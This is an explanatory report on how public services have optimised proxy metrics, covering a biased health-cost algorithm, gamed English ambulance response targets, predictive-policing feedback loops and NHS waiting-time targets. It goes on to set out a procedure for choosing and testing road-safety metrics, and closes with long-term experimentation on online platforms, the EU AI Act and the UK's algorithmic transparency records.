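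## What happened when other public services optimised a proxy?

Outside transport, researchers have sometimes had evidence that road authorities lack, such as medical records for everyone an algorithm scored, or data from a neighbouring country that set no target. They have used this evidence to study a health-care algorithm, two sets of targets in the National Health Service (NHS) and software that directs police patrols.

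### Equal costs, unequal illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large teaching hospital, using 2013–2015 records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

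The program used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% by predicted cost, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. A developer who checked the predictions only against actual costs would have found almost no bias. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

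The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A person has high costs only if they are ill and get treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which can't be known in advance, so 46.5% measures the disparity and not what a better model would achieve.

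They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the model target. These are the results for the top 3% of patients under each model:

| Model target | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
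| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness but about a quarter less of the total cost, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients could still defend predicting cost.

Doctors' review made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn at random from patients with the same scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health.

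The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. With that target, Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the count may still understate illness among people with poor access to care. The study also adopted the hospital's assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Testing this assumption would require a trial in which some eligible patients did not get a place.

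### Eight minutes

English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of "category A" calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes by March 2001. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares England with the rest of the United Kingdom, where governments set the same target but put less pressure on services to meet it. From 2002 to 2005, England rated each service from zero to three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got zero stars, and its chief executive could lose their job.

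Only 3 of 32 English services met the target in the year before the star ratings began, but 26 of 31 did in 2004-05. Wales was supposed to meet the target by the end of 2001 but never did. It set easier targets of 65% and then 60%, and missed those too. Scotland also stayed below 60%, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005-06. English services hardly improved their eight-minute record on less serious calls, which didn't affect their star ratings.

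Some of the improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the services, plotted each one's number of calls by response time. The numbers should fall fairly smoothly as response time increases. In about a third of services, staff had "corrected" times, and the plots showed sharp breaks around eight minutes. One service's plot had a large spike at exactly eight minutes.

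The inspectors tested whether a break could be due to chance by fitting a trend to calls with response times between 7:01 and 8:00 and using it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. If the trend predicted 400 calls and the log contained 150, staff had probably moved about 250 under the limit. Another service had spikes at every whole minute, but only because its staff had rounded the times.

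The commission estimated that the worst alterations had improved a service's result by at most 6%, compared with gains of up to 20% since 1999. If both figures are percentage points, most of the gain was real. But six points would be enough to move a service from failing to passing, for example from 70% to 76%.

This estimate covers only altered times. Services also decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share of calls they put there varied fivefold between services. Suppose a service gets 1,000 life-threatening calls and reaches 650 in time. If it reclassifies 134 of the late ones as less serious, its result rises from 65% to 75% without any patient being helped sooner. Staff at many services alleged that this happened. The commission found hard evidence of it at only one, but a Department of Health audit in 2006 found that some services had changed a call's urgency afterwards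 to fit the response time. Control-room staff in Wiltshire altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, after the commission had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

A service could also improve its result honestly but leave some patients worse off. Some services allegedly moved ambulances to towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes, leaving people in the countryside to wait longer.

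The case for the eight-minute target rests on cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping. Bevan and Hamblin cite a study in which 6% of Scottish patients seen within 14 minutes of a cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital. It estimated that 8% would have survived if crews had arrived within eight minutes, and 10% within five. Speed therefore matters, but nothing special happens at eight minutes. Cutting a response from 8 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 50 seconds would improve a service's score, but cutting one from seven minutes to four would not, even though the second patient would probably gain more. According to *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus*, cardiac arrests make up less than 5% of ambulance work, so evidence about them is a poor guide to most patients.

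Bevan and Hamblin wanted the government to also track an outcome, the share of cardiac-arrest patients whose hearts ambulance crews restart. If response times improved but that share didn't, inspectors would have a reason to check how the service had recorded its times.

The eight-minute standard lasted for years after the star ratings ended. In 2009-10 English services reached 74.3% of category A calls in time, and every service was between 70.8% and 78.3%, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011). When the Office published *NHS Ambulance Services* in 2017, the target also covered a group of calls that included strokes and heart attacks. A vehicle able to carry the patient had up to 19 minutes to arrive, so a paramedic on a motorbike could meet the eight-minute target for a stroke patient who still had no transport to hospital.

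NHS England redesigned the standard in 2017. The Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* explains that services now sort calls into four categories and should reach life-threatening ones in an average of seven minutes. The clock stops only when the most appropriate response arrives, so services can no longer meet the target by sending whatever is nearest. Because the target is an average, cutting a response from seven minutes to four also counts as much as cutting one from 11 to eight.

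Services have consistently missed the new targets since early 2021. That alone doesn't show that the measure is worse, because the services may be performing badly. Wankhade, Murphy and Heath told a House of Lords committee that the redesign had somewhat improved how the NHS evaluates ambulance services, but that response times still dominated at the expense of quality and outcomes.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

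Some police forces use software to predict where crime will happen and send patrols there. The software learns from police records, and officers mostly discover crime where they are sent. If the software then learns from those discoveries, it can send more patrols to an area because earlier patrols recorded crime there.

Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of patrols in district A and 11% in district B. The force has 1,000 patrols a week and divides them according to the crimes found the week before:

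| Week | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 |

District B has 52.4% of the crime, so the force divides its patrols correctly in week 2. But the patrols find more crime in B partly because more of them are there. The software doesn't correct for this, so it sends even more patrols to B in week 3. By week 24, B would get about 90% of the patrols.

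*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses the same two crime rates and proves that all patrols eventually go to B if the software receives data only on crimes that patrols discover. This can take a long time. If the force kept all its past records and started with 100 from each district, B would take about 135 weeks to reach even 60% of patrols. Where two districts have equal crime but unequal past records, the loop tends to preserve the inequality. A district that starts with 60% of the records will, on average, keep 60% of the patrols.

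They propose giving each discovery less weight where there are more patrols. In week 2, for example, dividing crimes by patrols gives 10% and 11% again. With this correction, their simulated patrols settled around the right split.

Lum and Isaac (2016) had already shown such a loop in *To predict and serve?*, using real police records from Oakland, California. They used a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The researchers ran these records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a predictive policing company. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for patrols at about twice the rate of White residents.

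They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the algorithm. It predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already picked. But no officer in Oakland acted on these predictions.

PredPol objected that it leaves drug crime out of its predictions because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check on police records. She argues more broadly that software will reproduce any unevenness in the records, whether it comes from patrols or from the public.

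*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) offers a stronger reply. Most predictive policing software uses crimes that victims report, such as burglary, and victims can report these whether or not a patrol is nearby. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and residents report crime in proportion to its true rate, district B ends up with 53.6% of the patrols instead of 100%. The busier of the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents would get about 60%, compared with a correct share of 56.7%.

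Victim reports therefore remove most of the error in this model. But in the researchers' simulations of PredPol itself, the software seemed prone to a loop even with many reported crimes. Relying on victim reports also assumes that people report crime equally everywhere. If residents of B called the police twice as readily as residents of A, the software would send B too many patrols even without a loop. Uneven crash reporting can misdirect road spending in the same way.

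A trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police tested the algorithm on actual patrols between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 small target areas, and either the algorithm or a human analyst was randomly assigned to choose them. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between the algorithm's days and the analyst's in the ethnic mix of people arrested. Arrests in the target areas were about twice as common on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

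Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, but random assignment makes their comparison fairly credible. As The Markup (2021) describes the researchers' point, the comparison shows that the software was no more biased than the analysts it replaced, but those analysts may have been biased too. The comparison also doesn't test for a feedback loop that builds up over months, because the two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions, and any crimes that patrols added to the records could have influenced both.

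### Shorter hospital queues

The NHS has long rationed planned operations by making people wait. From 2000, the English government set maximum waits, published each hospital's results and threatened managers who failed, a policy that became known as "targets and terror". In 2001, 12 hospitals got no stars and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. According to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, the maximum wait fell from 18 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2003, six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008.

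Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but not the same targets regime. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England. If, for example, the share of patients waiting more than six months fell from 25% to 10% in England and from 20% to 18% in Scotland, the estimated effect would be a fall of 13 percentage points. This assumes that without the targets, the share would have changed by the same amount in both countries.

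They found that the targets reduced long waits. In a later paper, *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) also compared hospitals within England to check whether the targets had led hospitals to neglect less closely monitored work, or whether patients were leaving hospital in worse health. They found no sign of either.

Bevan and Hamblin report that several other studies support the main result, finding that waits improved dramatically in England but at first got worse in Wales and Scotland. England's health service also received much more money in this period, but research they cite found that differences in total funding did not explain the gap between the countries. Scotland's published figures are a harder problem for the comparison because they left out large numbers of people who were waiting.

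The waiting-time target probably worked partly because it was close to what patients wanted. Someone who gets a new hip six months sooner benefits even if the operation goes no better, whereas a faster ambulance helps mainly if it improves the patient's care or chance of survival. Propper and colleagues suggest another reason, that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve.

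Even so, a maximum wait takes no account of urgency. If a surgeon has only one free slot, the target is better served by treating a patient with a minor problem who is a week from the limit than a patient in severe pain who joined the list last month.

Hospitals also gamed the target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Some left people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. This protected the hospitals' ratings but kept the ambulances from answering other calls, which the ambulance service had a target of reaching within eight minutes.

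## How should an agency choose a metric and keep checking it?

An agency rarely has enough evidence to prove that a metric is good, but it can often find out cheaply that one is bad. A sensible procedure has eight steps:

1. Write down whose harm counts and how deaths compare with injuries.
2. List what each candidate metric leaves out.
3. Test whether it predicts harm in later years and in other areas.
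4. Check how it responded to past schemes.
5. Rerun past decisions to see which choices would change.
6. Set limits on side effects.
7. Introduce the system in stages or at random, so that analysts can measure its effect.
8. State in advance what result would retire the metric.

A hypothetical city has 406 main junctions and enough money to treat 20. It could rank them by the empirical Bayes expected count of injury crashes, by hard braking per 1,000 vehicles, or by a design-risk score similar to iRAP's.

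### Before anyone ranks a junction

Councillors should take the first step, deciding how much each kind of harm counts, because it is a judgement about values. They decide that a death counts as much as ten serious injuries, and that a pedestrian's injury counts the same as a driver's. These junctions have only about four deaths a year, so one death could change the result of any test that used those weights. The analysts therefore test the metrics on KSI (killed or seriously injured) figures and use the weights only to compare the benefits of different treatments.

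They then list each metric's gaps, and how the city could look into them:

| Metric | What it leaves out | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | Most cyclists who fall alone, and people who avoid the junction | Hospital records, counts of people crossing |
| Hard braking | Drivers who never brake, and districts where few people use the app | Video, the number of vehicles sampled in each district |
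| Design-risk score | Drink-driving, and faults that nobody coded, such as poor signal timing | Site visits at night and in the rush hour |

Before the ranking starts, councillors need to decide how to handle some gaps in the metrics. For example, parents might tell the council that their children won't use a junction, and all three metrics may miss this. Councillors could reserve one or two places in the ranking for such junctions, or accept that the ranking will miss them.

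### Three lists of twenty

The analysts rank the junctions on data from years 1 to 3 and count KSI in years 4 to 6. They leave out six junctions that the city treated in between, because a successful treatment would make a correct prediction look wrong. The other 400 junctions had 240 KSI. A neighbouring city runs the same test on its own worst 5%.

| Ranking | Later KSI at its 20 junctions | Share of the city's total | Share in the neighbouring city |
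|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 48 | 20% | 19% |
| Design-risk score | 40 | 17% | 17% |
| Hard braking | 38 | 16% | 11% |
| Traffic alone | 34 | 14% | 14% |
| Random choice (average) | 12 | 5% | 5% |

Injury crashes do best, but not clearly better than the design score. Those two lists share nine junctions, which account for 24 of the casualties. The other 11 junctions on each list had 24 casualties for injury crashes and 16 for the design score. If the lists were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Hard braking does slightly better than traffic in the city and worse than traffic in the neighbouring area.

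Engineers had given pedestrians their own green phase at the six treated junctions. Hard braking rose by 15% because drivers met more red lights. There were 21 injury crashes over three years, compared with an expected 25. That difference could easily be chance, but evaluations in other cities had found that the same change reduced pedestrian injuries. An agency using hard braking as its metric would have judged the schemes to be failures. The design score improved at all six junctions, but this proves little because the formula adds points for a pedestrian phase whether or not it works at that junction.

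The city drops hard braking as a metric. It then applies the crash ranking and the design score to its last round of decisions, when a committee chose the six junctions. The crash ranking would have kept four of them and the design score three. If both had kept all six, the choice of metric would have made little difference. Where the lists differ, engineers visit the junctions to find out why. The cause may be as simple as a traffic island that the design survey missed.

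### Using two metrics at once

An agency could combine the metrics into a weighted score. Suppose junction P is worse than 98% of junctions for injury crashes but only 40% for design, while junction Q is worse than 75% for both. With equal weights, P scores 69 and Q scores 75. Ranking Q first could be a mistake if P has a local fault that the design formula doesn't cover. A weighted score also counts heavy traffic twice if traffic raises both metrics. And if a program optimises the score, it will improve whichever part is cheapest to change, perhaps by recommending new road markings everywhere.

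Another option is to set one target and put limits on the other measures. The city could rank junctions by injury crashes but reserve at least six places for those with one or two stars for pedestrians. Even a very high crash count would not then qualify a junction for one of the reserved places. But a junction rated 2.9 would qualify while one rated 3.0 would not, although the difference is trivial. An optimiser may also go right up to a limit if doing so improves its target. For example, a signal controller set to shorten queues while keeping pedestrian waits to 60 seconds or less could raise the wait from 35 seconds to 59 at every junction.

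The city could instead keep the rankings separate and ask people to review them. Reviewers can consider things the data miss, such as a school that is about to open, but they can also pick whichever ranking supports the junction they already favoured. Review is also not always effective. For example, doctors did little to offset the bias in the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The city can test its reviewers by giving the same files to two panels that don't confer. If the panels agree on few junctions, the result depends too much on who the reviewers are.

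Review is the best of the three methods for choosing 20 junctions, since the two lists contain only 31 between them. It is too slow for a signal controller that decides every few seconds, where fixed limits make more sense. A weighted score suits cases with too many options to review, provided somebody accountable is willing to defend the weights.

### Limits on side effects

A guardrail metric is a second measure that the algorithm does not optimise but that must not worsen beyond a set limit. The city chooses average speed, pedestrians' waiting time and the number of people walking and cycling as guardrails for its junction treatments. It includes the last one because a treatment can reduce casualties by discouraging people from walking or cycling.

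An agency should base a limit on the harm the limit is meant to prevent. If a treatment should prevent 20% of fatal and serious crashes, Nilsson's exponent of 3 implies that a 7.7% rise in average speed would cancel the benefit. The city allows a 2% rise, or about half a mile an hour on a street where traffic averages 26 mph, which would cancel about a quarter of the benefit. If that exponent is too high for slow streets, the limit is more cautious than this estimate implies.

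Checking three guardrail metrics at 20 junctions means 60 checks. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about three will give one even when nothing has changed, so engineers should measure again before they undo any work. They should be equally wary of an all-clear based on an hour of counting.

### A lottery for eleven places

The city treats the nine junctions on both lists, which leaves 11 places for the 22 that are on only one list. Engineers first replace any of the 22 that have no workable treatment with the next junction on the same list. The city then chooses 11 at random to treat. The other 11 go untreated for two years and serve as a comparison group.

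The city can't afford to treat all 22 junctions at once, so some will have to wait whichever method it uses, and the evidence doesn't show which ones should. Some residents will still object to leaving a dangerous junction to a lottery. Their objection is much stronger where engineers know of an urgent hazard, such as a signal that drivers can't see, and the city should fix those hazards outside the lottery.

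If the 22 junctions average 2.5 injury crashes a year each, the 11 that wait for treatment will have about 55 in two years. A treatment that cuts crashes by 30% would leave about 38 at the 11 treated junctions. The city would have a 40% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual 5% significance level, but three cities that ran the same lottery and pooled their results would have about an 84% chance. They would need far more junctions to learn whether treating junctions from the crash list or from the design list prevents more injuries.

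New software for traffic signals is easier to test than a rebuilt junction, because engineers can switch it off. They could run the old and new programs in randomly chosen weeks at the same junctions and compare speeds, near misses and waiting times. Drivers may take a few days to adjust after each change, so analysts should leave those days out of the comparison.

### An outcome kept in reserve

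The city should keep at least one measure of harm out of the ranking and out of performance targets. Once police-recorded crashes determine who gets money or credit, people have a reason to influence the records, and the ranking will favour junctions where errors happen to inflate the count. Hospital or ambulance records could show whether a fall in the police figures is real. If police-recorded injuries fall by 20% but ambulance crews treat as many people as before at the same junctions, the city should check whether people have stopped reporting crashes.

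Linked data would make this easier. The Department for Transport has made securely linking police collision records and health-care records a shared priority with NHS England and the health department.

The same crash may appear in both sets of records, so a second source doesn't remove the effect of luck. The city must also check the ranking against data from later years than those used to produce it. If the city reserves hospital data for the check, the ranking misses most cyclists who fall alone. It could reduce this problem by using older hospital data to choose junctions and newer data to check the results.

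The last step is to write down what result would lead the agency to replace the metric. The crash list captured 14 more KSI than the traffic list, and the city decides to replace the crash metric if that lead falls below seven in the next three-year test. If the lists overlap as much as before, this rule would wrongly replace the metric about 13% of the time when the true lead is still 14, and correctly replace it about 87% of the time when it has become no better than traffic. A rule that replaced the metric only if the lead vanished would wrongly replace a good metric about 1% of the time, but would miss one that is no better than traffic half the time.

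The city should also repeat its tests whenever the data change, for example when the police adopt a new way to record severity. It needs to set these rules before it sees the results, because officials who have spent years on a metric can usually think of a reason to keep it.

### What online companies do

Online companies have a similar problem. They want to know how a change will affect use of their service in six months, but most of their experiments last days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. These are mostly professional consensus, and the researchers acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

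Much of the workshop's advice suits a road authority. Participants preferred simple proxies to elaborate ones, because managers need to know why a number has changed. They also thought that a proxy works well only among experiments of the same kind. One gave the example of a company that finds that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sends everybody a notification every seven days, it can raise seven-day activity without raising 60-day activity. Similarly, a city shouldn't use what it learned about braking from resurfacing schemes to judge new signals. Participants also supported rerunning past decisions, and concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

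Other platform practices don't transfer to road safety. Sigerson and colleagues found that the long-term outcome, measured early, is often hard to beat as a proxy. A platform with millions of users can learn a lot from a week of visits, but the 20 junctions on the city's crash list average one KSI every three weeks. The study's participants made an exception for infrequent events, such as travel bookings.

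Large platforms also run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, while the city has six past schemes. Platforms can stop a harmful test within days, but a rebuilt junction may stay for decades, and people using it can be killed.

Most participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run. This offers a road authority little reassurance, because it often compares two different quantities, such as braking and deaths, whereas the platforms often compare early and late values of the same one. Even platforms have had reversals. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month by most measures but lower after two years.

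Agencies can partly adopt a statistical technique that platforms use to check proxies. A platform can randomly split the users in an experiment, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. This prevents the same chance errors from affecting both measurements and creating a false link. A city could measure braking on odd dates and crashes on even ones, but a general fall in traffic would still reduce both and could make them seem linked.

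### Traffic lights under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, some of these choices will be subject to legal requirements. The AI Act, formally *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks and control the quality of their data. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. Under Article 15, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

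The Act doesn't prescribe an accuracy metric for traffic lights. A supplier might therefore declare how precisely its controller counts queueing cars, a metric that doesn't measure injuries. The city can ask for other measures in its contract, such as results for near misses with pedestrians.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. The system must directly protect people or property from physical harm, and its user must be a body that the member state has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* web page classes AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic without directly triggering changes. A program that ranks junctions for treatment would probably not be high-risk either,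 because people decide what to build and a wrong ranking does not itself change the road.

This guidance is a non-binding draft that predates the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Under the amendment, AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore couldn't avoid the rules merely by describing a signal controller as a tool for cutting delay.

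The amendment also postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### A public record with "N/A" under performance

The EU's rules don't govern a British council that uses such a system in Britain. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies describe their algorithms on a government website. The standard is mandatory for central government departments and some of their agencies, but only recommended for councils. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced 26 records from central government and ten from devolved and local bodies.

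One of them concerns the MOT, the roadworthiness test that most British vehicles must pass every year. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) uses an algorithm to help decide which garages its examiners should visit. DVSA's *MOT Risk Rating* explains that the algorithm rates about 64,000 testers and 23,000 garages red, amber or green each month. Previously, the agency prioritized garages it had not visited for a long time. Examiners see the rating alongside other information, and the agency doesn't use it to discipline anyone.

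The program uses local outlier factor, a method that scores testers by how unusual their results are compared with those of similar testers. The model target is therefore unusual results, which are a proxy for bad testing. The method could give a high score to a careful tester in a lax district and miss testers who all take the same shortcut.

These disclosures are useful, but the record has only "N/A" under "model performance", "alternatives considered" and "impact assessment". DVSA adds that it is reviewing the tool's accuracy and effectiveness. A government case study, *How the Department for Transport used AI to improve MOT testing*, reports that what appears to be an earlier version halved examiners' preparation time, and that disciplinary action increased. That version also used garages' disciplinary histories, so past visits could have raised a garage's score and led to more visits,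 as with police patrols.

The agency could test the current tool by sending some examiners to garages chosen at random. If they found serious faults at 10% of those garages and at 30% of red-rated ones, the rating would be helping them find bad testing. To learn whether it also makes roads safer, the agency would have to follow the vehicles those garages had passed and count the crashes caused by defects.
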